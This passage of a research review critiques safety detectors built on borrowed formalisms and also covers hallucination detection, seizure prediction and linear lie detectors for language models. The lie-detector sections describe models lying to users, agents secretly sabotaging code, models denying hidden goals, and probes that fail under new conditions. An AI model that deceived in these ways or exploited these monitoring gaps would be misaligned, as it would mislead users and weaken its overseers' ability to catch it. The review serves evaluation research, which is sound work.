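| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 77.5% | 85.0% |

The quantum convolutional network had higher precision: 90% of the images it flagged were true positives, compared with 85% for the classical network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that quantum encoding may help control false positives. But their figures are consistent with a test set of 160 images in which the quantum network made five fewer false alarms than the classical one and missed six more positives. A stricter threshold would have the same kind of effect on any classifier. The classical network also had a slightly higher AUROC (0.9305, compared with 0.9150).

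The other two pairs were reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to get from 000000 to 111111 on a six-dimensional cube. One quantum agent succeeded 94% of the time with 66 parameters, and its classical counterpart succeeded every time with 422. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage in parameter efficiency, but they did not test a smaller classical agent. If each action flips one digit, an agent only has to avoid flipping digits that are already 1, and a linear rule with 36 weights can do that. The classical agent trained in 10 seconds, compared with 31 minutes for the quantum one, so it would be quick to test whether training finds this rule.

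### Answer length as a hallucination detector

An even simpler baseline for hallucination detectors is the length of the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several detectors with three measures of length: the length of one answer, the average length of ten answers to the same question, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and another language model judged whether they were correct. These are the average AUROCs over three sets of factual questions.

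| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a model's generated words were under its own probabilities. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. EigenScore and effective rank both measure how spread out a model's internal states are. Effective rank uses the entropy of a matrix's singular values, so it is closely related to von Neumann entropy.

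Average length beat effective rank on both models, and on Mistral it beat every other score except semantic entropy. Semantic entropy beat every length score on both models, and perplexity and length-normalized entropy also did so on Llama. The standard deviation of lengths came close to the best scores on Llama but was the worst score on Mistral. Picking the best length score for each model after seeing these results would therefore make length look better than it is.

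EigenScore and effective rank may work largely by tracking length, since their correlations with length ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Semantic entropy's correlations with length were 0.44 and 0.63.

Many earlier evaluations made this problem worse by using flawed labels. They counted an answer as correct only if it shared enough words with a reference answer, as measured by a score called ROUGE-L. If the reference is a single word and a correct answer of n words contains it, the score is

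$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

When answers are scored by word overlap with a one-word reference, the usual cut-off of 0.3 counts every correct answer of six or more words as a hallucination. For example, "The capital of France is the city of Paris" scores 0.2 against the reference "Paris". A detector that tracks length will then appear to detect hallucinations even when the answers are true.

When the researchers replaced these labels with the language model's judgments, most scores fell. For Mistral's answers to one set of questions, with no example answers in the prompt, AUROC dropped from 0.925 to 0.678 for effective rank and from 0.852 to 0.584 for perplexity. It fell less for semantic entropy, from 0.836 to 0.729. Some scores rose for Llama, so the flawed labels did not always inflate a detector's score. In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing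 the facts raised AUROC under the word-overlap labels from 0.852 to as much as 0.964.

The language model's new labels are more accurate than ROUGE-L's but imperfect. Three people checked 200 answers and judged that only 40% of those ROUGE-L had marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those the language model had marked wrong. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on typical answers.

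### A quantum tensor network detector

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, add a quantum-inspired correction to semantic entropy. Their method asks a model the same question repeatedly and turns the probabilities of its answers into a smooth curve. It then constructs a Hamiltonian that has this curve as one of its stable states, perturbs the Hamiltonian slightly and calculates how much its states change. The result is an uncertainty U for each answer's probability p. Finally, the method replaces p with the value q that maximizes

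$$-\log\left(q^2+(1-q)^2\right)-\frac{\lambda}{U}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term pulls q towards one half. The second keeps q close to p, but weakens as U grows. λ controls the balance between them. The detector groups the answers by meaning and computes the Rényi entropy of the groups, −log Σp², which gives more weight to common answers than ordinary entropy does.

Vipulanandan and colleagues compared the detector with semantic entropy, two simpler entropies, a classifier trained on the model's internal states, and a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. They did not compare it with answer length or with several newer refinements of semantic entropy that they cite.

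Vipulanandan and colleagues tested 116 combinations of model, dataset, numerical precision and answer length. They summarize the results as win rates, the share of combinations in which one method beats another, and report that their detector consistently came out ahead. A method that is better by only 0.001 every time has a win rate of 100%, and they don't give an average margin. In their captions, they describe the detector's performance as "in par or even higher". The 116 combinations also overlap heavily, because many use the same questions with compressed versions of the same model.

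The only ablation switches the whole correction off, which leaves the detector slightly worse than ordinary semantic entropy. Turning the correction on improves AUROC over a wide range of λ, so it helps, but this doesn't show that the quantum calculation is the reason. The calculation enters the formula only through U, which appears only in the ratio λ/U. If U were the same for every answer, tuning λ would absorb it, and the correction would simply be a pull towards one half.

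That pull might be useful without any quantum theory. A very strong pull gives every answer the same weight, so the score depends only on how many answers fall into each group, while a very weak one leaves the original probabilities in place. A constant U would therefore blend two familiar ways of computing the entropy. The paper omits two further ablations that would isolate the quantum part: fixing U at a constant and retuning λ, or shuffling the values of U among the answers.

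The worked example in the paper also changes both the entropy formula and the probabilities at once. When asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States, the model answered "Saudi Arabia" five times out of ten and gave five other countries once each. Vipulanandan and colleagues report an entropy of 0.225 for ordinary semantic entropy and 0.130 for their method, and they attribute the reduction to their treatment of uncertainty. But the Rényi entropy of the uncorrected probabilities is 0.101, so changing the formula lowered the value and the quantum-inspired correction then raised it. They also state that the correction makes "Saudi Arabia" more probable, but in their table its probability falls from 0.888 to 0.859.

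### What makes a baseline fair

A baseline must have access to the same information as the method being tested. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes and no more than 0.541 for methods that sample several answers, including EigenScore. But the probes used activations recorded while each model processed ready-made true and false answers, whereas the sampling methods received only the question. If every question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, a score based on the question alone has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Aiersilan attributes the result to this mismatch rather than to a weakness of the sampling methods. EigenScore had average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.75 in *The Illusion of Progress*, where it scored the models' own answers.

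The probes also need a simple baseline. They reached at least 0.997 on the HaluEval dataset, but *The Illusion of Progress* reports that hallucinated answers in that dataset tend to be longer than correct ones. Answer length might therefore explain part of the result.

Matching parameter counts does not ensure that a comparison treats models equally. Bowles and colleagues point out that parameters play different roles in different kinds of model, and they chose as baselines the standard methods that people use on small datasets. They tuned every model by the same procedure but tried different numbers of settings, with 27 combinations for one quantum model and 108 for another. Some quantum models became more accurate when the researchers later shrank the input values, a change the original search had not covered.

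Defenders of a formalism can rightly object that a tuned baseline may itself be overfitted. The selection effect that favoured quantum models in the best-of-20 simulation can equally favour a critic's baselines. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 and a critic tries 20 simple scores, each with a true AUROC of 0.75, on 30 cases per class. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.87 on average, and the critic will wrongly conclude that the formalism is worse than a trivial feature.

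Aiersilan, for example, chose the best layer for each probe by its score on the held-out data. With pure noise, this selection would give an AUROC of only about 0.63, so it can't explain AUROCs above 0.9. It could matter a great deal when comparing methods with similar scores.

Critics, like inventors, can avoid this by preregistering their candidates and choosing among them on the training data. In the example above, the critic's score on new cases would then average 0.75 and the detector's 0.80, although telling them apart reliably would take far more than 30 cases per class.

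## What happened when detectors were tested again

Testing a detector on new cases is the surest way to check it, but the problems a retest can expose depend on how much it differs from the original test. In the most basic check, a second team reruns the published code on the original data. This can expose programming errors and undocumented settings, but any result that arose by chance will recur. Generating new data by the same procedure, with every setting fixed, usually exposes chance results and threshold leakage. The team has to change conditions such as the environment, the kind of agent or the language model to expose results that depend on the design of the task.

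A detector can pass one of these checks and fail another. Altman's detector would probably separate any number of new runs of its two agents, but it failed when he moved it to a corridor.

Few formalism-based safety detectors appear to have undergone any of these checks by an independent team. Nobody seems to have published one for Altman's protocol, HalluZig, the toroidal monitor or the quantum tensor network detector. The closest to an exception is EigenScore, which *The Illusion of Progress* tested on new answers with better labels. Outside AI safety, Girrbach and colleagues re-tested neural persistence, and the brain index inspired by integrated information held up on new patients. Two older cases, one from medicine and one from image recognition, have a longer record of re-testing.

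### Chaos theory and epileptic seizures

Almost 1% of people have epilepsy, and drugs fail to control it in about 30% of them. Even a few minutes' warning of a seizure would let them take precautions. Since the 1980s, researchers have looked for warning signs in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Many of the measures they tried came from chaos theory, which studies systems that follow fixed rules but are very hard to predict. One of these, the correlation density, is the share of pairs of recorded states that lie within a fixed distance of each other. Researchers had reported that it falls before seizures.

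McSharry, Smith and Tarassenko (2002), in *Comparison of predictability of epileptic seizures*, found several design flaws in such studies and suggested that the fall in correlation density may only reflect a rise in the signal's variance, which can be computed without chaos theory. If readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 28% of pairs lie within 0.5 of each other. If the standard deviation doubles and nothing else changes, the share drops to 14%.

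The early studies also used short recordings that the researchers had selected. Mormann, Kreuz and colleagues (2003), in *On the Predictability of Seizures*, instead used more than 300 hours of continuous recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of five patients. They compared each measure's values before seizures with its values in seizure-free periods. As a control, they gave the seizures false times and checked whether a measure "predicted" those equally well. Measures computed from a single electrode did no better than chance, so the earlier results for such measures did not replicate. Measures of how closely two electrodes' signals moved together predicted seizures significantly better than chance. Two members of the team, Klaus Lehnertz and Christian Elger, had published an early positive result using chaos theory in 1998.

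The full study, *On the predictability of epileptic seizures* (Mormann, Kreuz and colleagues, 2005), compared 30 measures. Linear measures performed at least as well as nonlinear ones, and many measures from earlier studies were not significant. Single-electrode measures reached significance in only one type of analysis, which treated each electrode and each seizure separately and let the reference level adapt over time. In that analysis, they changed 5 to 30 minutes before a seizure. The two-electrode measures changed at least four hours before a seizure.

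The brain therefore seems to change before a seizure, but nonlinear mathematics gave no advantage in detecting the change. However, the re-test covered only five people, and its several types of analysis gave the single-electrode measures several chances to succeed.

Seizure prediction also has a problem similar to threshold tuning, because the researcher chooses how long after an alarm a seizure still counts as predicted. If a patient has seizures at random, one every ten hours on average, an alarm at a random moment is right about 10% of the time when it covers the next hour and 33% of the time when it covers the next four. Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, in *Seizure prediction*, recommend comparing every algorithm with random alarms issued at the same rate. They also describe contests in 2007 and 2009 that tested algorithms on continuous recordings from three people. There were fewer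 than ten entrants, and none did better than chance.

Later studies succeeded by using much more data. Contests in 2014 and 2016 attracted more than 1,200 participants, and the best algorithms reached AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.81. The 2014 winner's performance fell by only 8% on a much larger dataset. In a separate trial, researchers implanted a warning device in 15 people and fitted a personal algorithm for each of the nine who had enough seizures. The algorithms ran in real time for four months, and all nine did better than chance.

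Even here, some individual results are based on only a few seizures. Two patients had just three each, and the device warned of all of them. In one patient, it signalled high risk 31% of the time, so randomly timed warnings would have had about a 3% chance of catching all three seizures. In the other, it signalled high risk only 3% of the time, so the chance was about 1 in 37,000. In the six patients for whom the device worked less well, it caught 54% to 71% of seizures.

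There has been progress, but the old mistakes persist. Shafiezadeh (2024) warns that researchers usually test modern AI predictors on random splits of the data, which can leak information between training and test sets. *Seizure forecasting* (Karoly, Stirling and colleagues, 2026) reports that seizure risk follows biological rhythms and patient-specific patterns, but that clinical use remains limited.

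### Detectors of altered images

The second case took months instead of decades. Changes that people barely notice can make a classifier misread an image. By 2017, researchers had proposed many detectors for these altered images, called adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten of the detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against images made without the detector in mind. Against images made to evade the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Most of the ten used familiar tools, such as principal component analysis or a second neural network.

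In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues then proposed a detector based on a less familiar measure. Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If 10 other images lie within a distance of 1 and 40 within a distance of 2, doubling the distance has multiplied the count by four, as it would on a flat surface, so the local dimension is 2. An eightfold increase would make it 3. Ma and colleagues reported that altered images had higher values than normal ones, and that their detector clearly beat earlier methods. Their own attempts to evade it failed.

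Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the detector the same year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, along with eight other defences accepted at the same conference. The detector missed altered images that the classifier misread with high confidence, even when the images had not been designed to evade it. Six of the nine defences failed completely and one failed partly. The two that held up trained the classifier on altered images instead of trying to detect them.

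The failure appeared only under changed conditions. Rerunning Ma and colleagues' code or testing more images of the kinds they had used would not have exposed it, and their original figures may well have been accurate for those images. Ten detectors without an unusual formalism had failed in much the same way a year earlier.

### Lie detectors built from ordinary statistics

Linear lie detectors are a useful comparison because they apply ordinary statistics to a problem close to Altman's. They are meant to detect from a language model's activations whether it is being honest.

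A common way to build a deception detector is to give a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear probe is then trained to tell from the model's activations which instruction it received. An early probe of this kind had AUROCs above 0.96 in scenarios such as concealing insider trading. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten datasets and was only 0.374 on one of them. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, though these probes may have used shortcuts specific to each dataset.

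*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar gap in another model. Ordinary logistic probes had an average AUROC of 0.47 across four kinds of lie, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the kind being tested. For one kind, in which a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, their AUROC was about 0.14, meaning they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

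A detector can have a high average score despite such failures. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a linear probe on DolusChat, a dataset in which a model can conceal sensitive facts from a user. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B. But this figure pooled lies the researchers had instructed the model to tell with lies it told unprompted, and only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses were unprompted.

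A pooled AUROC averages over all the lies, so each kind counts in proportion to its numbers. A detector that ranked every instructed lie perfectly but did no better than chance on the unprompted ones would still score about 0.95 here. To examine the unprompted lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each one with a truthful response to the same situation. The lie received the higher score 61% of the time when they trained the probe on the model's own responses, and 54% of the time when they used ready-made ones. Instructed lies received the higher score 90% to 100% of the time across the two models and both kinds of training data. At the threshold they would have used in practice, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the 70-billion-parameter model's.

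Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unprompted lies are subtle. Some reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response does. In one example, an AI system tells a religious leader that explosives passed through its checkpoint, using nearly the same words in the response labeled a lie as in the truthful one. A low score may be correct if a response's label as a lie is doubtful.

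Other studies suggest that the instruction to lie itself affects detector results. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on instructed lies did no better than chance on spontaneous ones, while probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns that a pooled AUROC partly measures which prompt produced a response. On one dataset, a detector based on a model's confidence scored 0.793 with responses to prompts that requested false content and 0.732 when those responses were excluded.

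### A probe that fell from 1.000 to 0.171

A single successful re-test can also mislead. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested several detectors on a model instructed to keep a user's gender secret. An earlier linear probe had reached an AUROC of 0.91 on other lies but scored 0.68 on this model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was no better than guessing. A newer probe, which read the model's activations as it answered the follow-up question "Did you lie?", reached 0.90 to 0.93.

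Three months later, that newer probe failed a different test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave language models personas that contradict known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected a false answer from each persona and a true answer to the same question from the ordinary assistant. At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. They then placed both answers after the persona's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for six of the probes on Gemma 4 31B.

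| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.931 | 0.547 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.940 | 0.838 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.672 | 0.215 |
| DolusChat | 0.905 | 0.955 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.964 | 0.988 |

A probe that detected only the prompt would have fallen to about 0.5. The "Did you lie?" probe's score of 0.171 means it usually rated the true answer as the lie. This may be because the true answer now went against the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues tested this idea with arithmetic questions in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the nine earlier probes they list scored below 0.2. But on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored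 0.990 on this test and still failed with the personas, so that failure must have another cause.

Research on animals has had the same weakness. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares evidence that AI systems scheme with claims from the 1970s that apes had learned language. Those claims collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, instead of only the impressive ones. The trainers had unknowingly been cueing the right signs. A system prompt that differs between honest and deceptive examples can give a probe a similar cue.

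### Why the right labels are hard to get

Some disagreements between these tests come from the labels. Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead by instinct, from tactical deception, such as a poker player bluffing to make an opponent believe something false. To tell the two apart in a language model, a researcher would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Each kind of example would need a separate investigation.

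Role-play adds another ambiguity, because a model that lies as a fictional character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a false statement may be sincere. Smith and colleagues consider several remedies, such as using the model's written reasoning to label lies or studying deception that occurs naturally. They think each could help but none is sufficient alone.

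The definition of a lie can reverse a result. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, even when it agrees with the persona. They chose this definition because users receive the same false information either way. If a lie meant contradicting the persona's beliefs instead, every label in the second persona test would flip, and the score of 0.171 would become 0.829. But the "Did you lie?" probe probably doesn't detect that kind of lie either, because in a separate test with characters who privately held false beliefs, it ranked the true answers above the characters' beliefs every time.

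Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model has good reason to know are false, such as a report that a test passed after tool output showed that it failed. They can label these cases from the transcript alone, but they still have to check a detector trained on them against lies that the transcript doesn't reveal.

### Lie detectors that held up

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach on a large scale in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, half of them containing known falsehoods, and trained several kinds of probe on them. One probe was a small transformer (a type of neural network) that reads activations across many layers and words at once.

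They then tested the probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, but their transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the text which was which. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found earlier probes ineffective in this setting.

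The probes also did well at detecting agents that secretly pursued a second task while writing code. Their best AUROCs on two benchmarks were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agents' actions. More training data improved the results.

These successes have limits. The researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the second task, so the sabotage was not spontaneous. They also used a different follow-up question for each benchmark, because the more general question produced false alarms on the longer benchmark. Most of the training data was artificial, and no independent team appears to have re-tested the probes yet.

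The DolusChat probe in the persona test also partly succeeded, scoring at least 0.90 on all three models when both answers followed the same prompt. This may be because its training data also paired honest and deceptive answers to identical prompts. But in the study by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, a detector trained on the same dataset for one of those models, Llama 3.3 70B, performed close to chance on unprompted lies. It is therefore hard to call a detector reliable without specifying which kinds of lies it is meant to detect.

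von Klinski and colleagues' own probe never fell below 0.900 on average in any persona test. To train it, they added examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that obedience could no longer stand in for dishonesty. A version with these examples but no new subject matter did equally well, which suggests that the examples caused the improvement. The researchers designed both the probe and the tests, however, and they expect that it has weaknesses they have not found.

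A detector may still rank lies above truthful responses under new conditions but raise too many false alarms to manage. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight* reports that detectors tested on data from the dataset they were trained on caught 90% of lies while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of truthful responses, in all models with more than a billion parameters. When the detectors were trained on a different dataset and still set to catch 90% of lies, the false-positive rate for the Qwen models rose above 30%.

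### What a formalism adds to the problem

Simple lie detectors can fail as badly as Altman's did when conditions change, so a failed transfer is not evidence that a borrowed formalism was at fault. The training data may contain a shortcut, or the signal may mean different things in different settings. Either problem can affect a detector based on logistic regression as easily as one based on von Neumann entropy.

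The comparison is imperfect because labels are certain in a gridworld but often uncertain in lie detection. Some apparent failures of lie detectors may be disagreements over what counts as a lie, which would make those detectors look worse than they are.

Simple probes already leave researchers plenty of choices, and a formalism could make matters worse by adding more. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Together, the layer, the set of facts and the choice of words to read explained less than 6%. Picking the best wording for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while a single wording chosen on separate validation examples raised it only to 0.721. The researchers present 0.797 as a ceiling, not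 as expected performance.

Two studies come close to isolating the effect of more elaborate mathematics, because they applied simple and complex methods to the same data. In the seizure study by Mormann and colleagues, linear measures did at least as well as nonlinear ones, and the choice between one electrode and two mattered more than the choice between linear and nonlinear. Moustafa and colleagues compared logistic regression with a probe that also used products of activations and with several geometric methods. Averaged across the four kinds of lie, every method scored between 0.41 and 0.48. Extra complexity brought no general benefit in either study, but it also didn't clearly cause the failures. *Telling FIBS* suggests that a more flexible probe can help when the training data is large and varied.

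Fewer people may also be able to check work that uses an unusual formalism. von Klinski and colleagues could re-test many earlier probes on three models in one study, partly because the probes were all linear classifiers that used the same kind of input. Five years passed before anyone thoroughly compared neural persistence with the variance of the weights, and that comparison required new proofs. But far more researchers work on lie detection than on topological measures of neural networks, so the delay may reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of expertise.

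Nobody appears to have published the direct experiment needed to separate these explanations. Researchers could tune formalism-based and ordinary detectors on the same toy tasks, with the same number of settings for each, then freeze them and measure how much performance each loses on new agents and in new environments. If the formalism-based detectors lost more, they could vary the number of settings to see whether the extra choices were responsible.

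## How such results are produced, published and filtered

Few researchers have much reason to test whether the formalism makes a difference, because the experiment would take considerable work and a null result would be hard to publish. In the quantum literature that Bowles and colleagues surveyed, only 3 of 55 papers reported that a quantum model had failed to beat a classical one.

When null results go unpublished, the positive ones become less trustworthy. Suppose researchers try 100 borrowed formalisms, of which 10 are useful. A strict test with a 5% false-positive rate might detect 8 of the useful ones and give false positives for 4 or 5 of the other 90. If researchers publish only their successes, readers see about a dozen positive results, more than a third of them spurious. With the 60.7% false-positive rate that Simmons and colleagues found for flexible analysis, about 55 useless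 formalisms would appear to succeed, and roughly 85% of the published successes would be spurious.

### What reviewers reward

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue that peer review in machine learning rewards technical novelty, and that many papers emphasize complex models and fancy mathematics, perhaps to satisfy reviewers. They call one result "mathiness", a term from the economist Paul Romer. Such papers mix formal and informal claims without making clear how they are related. The mathematics makes a weak argument look deep, and vague definitions hide problems in the theory. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations to a paper. The colleague didn't approve of the system, but knew that equations tend to convince reviewers even when they are hard to decipher.

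Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize technical terms whose everyday meanings suggest more than the researchers have demonstrated. Altman's term "entanglement entropy", for example, suggests that the two halves of his machine are coupled, but his published formula contains no coupling.

Their paper is an argument illustrated with examples, many from their own work and that of researchers they admire. They describe their account of the causes as speculation. Some of the examples show that a method can be useful despite the mathiness of the paper presenting it. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than those Adam was meant for. The proof was later found to be wrong, but Adam's strong experimental results didn't depend on it.

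Novelty can be a poor guide to whether a method works. In their survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of seven research competitions in which AI agents propose and implement new methods. The correlation between the methods' rated novelty and their performance was −0.06. The survey notes that the ratings may still have been accurate, since a new idea can fail.

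*Rejoinder* (2026), part of a discussion about peer review at a leading machine learning conference, reports that submissions have grown exponentially, partly because researchers use AI, and that the supply of qualified reviewers cannot keep up. A typical submission gets three to five review scores. If 2% of reviewers understood both persistent homology and safety evaluation, four reviewers assigned at random would include at least one of them about 8% of the time. Conferences try to match papers to reviewers' expertise, which improves the odds, but a reviewer chosen for knowing topology may not notice a weak baseline.

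### Do readers find meaningless mathematics impressive?

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether irrelevant mathematics improves readers' opinions of research. He recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation to the first abstract for a random half of the participants and to the second for the other half. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

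| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain was statistically significant but small, less than a quarter of the standard deviation between participants. The effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

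Most machine learning reviewers would belong in the first row, where the equation had no detectable benefit. The 95% interval for that group runs from about −6 to 3, so a large benefit is unlikely. This is some evidence that equations don't easily impress reviewers in technical fields. But anyone who could read Eriksson's equation could see that it was out of place, whereas a density matrix in a paper on AI agents might look appropriate to a computer scientist who has never used one. Eriksson cites a related study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Readers may therefore need knowledge of the particular subject to avoid being misled, and few safety researchers have that knowledge of quantum theory or topology.

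Equations can also put readers off. *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* cites evidence that heavy use of them impedes communication in biology. A formalism might therefore help a paper both by impressing some readers and by discouraging others from checking it. The spoof *From Zero to Hero* (2023) jokes about this by presenting an algorithm for making a paper's equations more complicated so that a conference will accept it.

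### A threshold for flourishing from fluid dynamics

In a 2005 paper, the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346. They said the lower limit applied to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013 the paper had 322 scholarly citations, and the lower limit, rounded to 3 to 1, was in the subtitle of a popular book.

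The figure of 2.9013 came from the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection in fluids. They contain three constants, σ, b and r, and r measures roughly how strongly the fluid tends to convect. When r is large enough, steady flow becomes unstable and the motion can become chaotic. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, reconstructed how Fredrickson and Losada got from there to human emotions:

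1. Losada had observed 60 business teams of eight people in meetings. For each team he counted "nexi", which seem to be pairs of members whose behaviour was correlated over time. The average was 32 for high-performing teams, 22 for medium ones and 18 for low ones.
2. He declared that r was equal to this count, without giving a reason.
3. He and a colleague, Emily Heaphy, then related r to the ratio of positive to negative statements with the formula (r − 17)/b. The 17 is 1 more than 16, the starting value they had used in their computer simulation.
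4. Fredrickson and Losada identified flourishing with chaos, and inserted the value of r at which steady flow becomes unstable.

That value is

$$r_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\sigma(\sigma+b+3)}{\sigma-b-1}$$

With σ = 10 and b = 8/3, it is 24.7368, and the formula in step 3 gives (24.7368 − 17)/(8/3) = 2.9013.

Barry Saltzman had picked those values of σ and b in 1962 to illustrate convection. Brown and colleagues point out that if humans had eight fingers on each hand, he might have chosen σ = 16, and the threshold for human happiness would be 4.17. The starting value is just as arbitrary, because it has essentially no effect on the chaotic system's long-run behavior. Starting at 10 instead of 16 would have moved the threshold to 5.15.

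The formula appeared to fit the data very well, giving ratios of 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the three kinds of team, compared with observed ratios of 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363. But a straight line has two adjustable constants, which can be set to match any two points, so only the third point tests the fit. Brown and colleagues think the constants were chosen afterwards to match the data. They also found that none of the papers presented the data needed to show that the teams' emotions followed the Lorenz equations. The butterfly-shaped plots said to come from the teams were simulations of the equations.

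Fredrickson and Losada also had ordinary evidence. Flourishing students averaged a ratio of 3.2 positive to negative emotions, compared with 2.3 for the others. This fits the unsurprising idea that more positive emotion goes with better outcomes, which Brown and colleagues don't dispute. The precise threshold, however, came only from the borrowed equations. Fredrickson accepted that the modelling was questionable but continued to defend the benefits of a higher ratio. The journal withdrew the modelling and the critical values.

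The error lasted eight years, although most of the steps can be questioned without advanced mathematics. Most psychologists couldn't easily check the differential equations, and physicists had little reason to read the paper. Finnish researchers observed in 2008 that the reasoning behind the equations was unclear, but this attracted little attention. Brown, a graduate student in positive psychology, later became suspicious of the paper and recruited Sokal, a physicist, to help examine it.

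### Language models as collaborators

Someone who wanted to borrow a formalism once had to learn enough of it to write the equations and the code. A language model can now write both, and its replies to the user may also describe the result as important.

In September 2025, a LessWrong user called eggsyntax published a guide for people in this position, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. Its warning signs include a long conversation in which a model confirms the breakthrough, an author who has never published peer-reviewed research in the field, and a mixture of several fields. Physics, AI and consciousness are common subjects, and "quantum", "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence" are common words. The guide proposes three steps:

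1. Give a written summary to a different model, with no memory of earlier conversations, and ask for a critical analysis without revealing who wrote it. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, preregister what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the data and the preregistration, and politely ask for feedback.

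One commenter objected that the second step describes only some kinds of science, since researchers also build instruments, explore data without a hypothesis and find simpler explanations of known results. Eggsyntax agreed with most of this, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse to skip the test. Many of the failed theories eggsyntax had read contained much more basic errors, such as adding quantities with different units.

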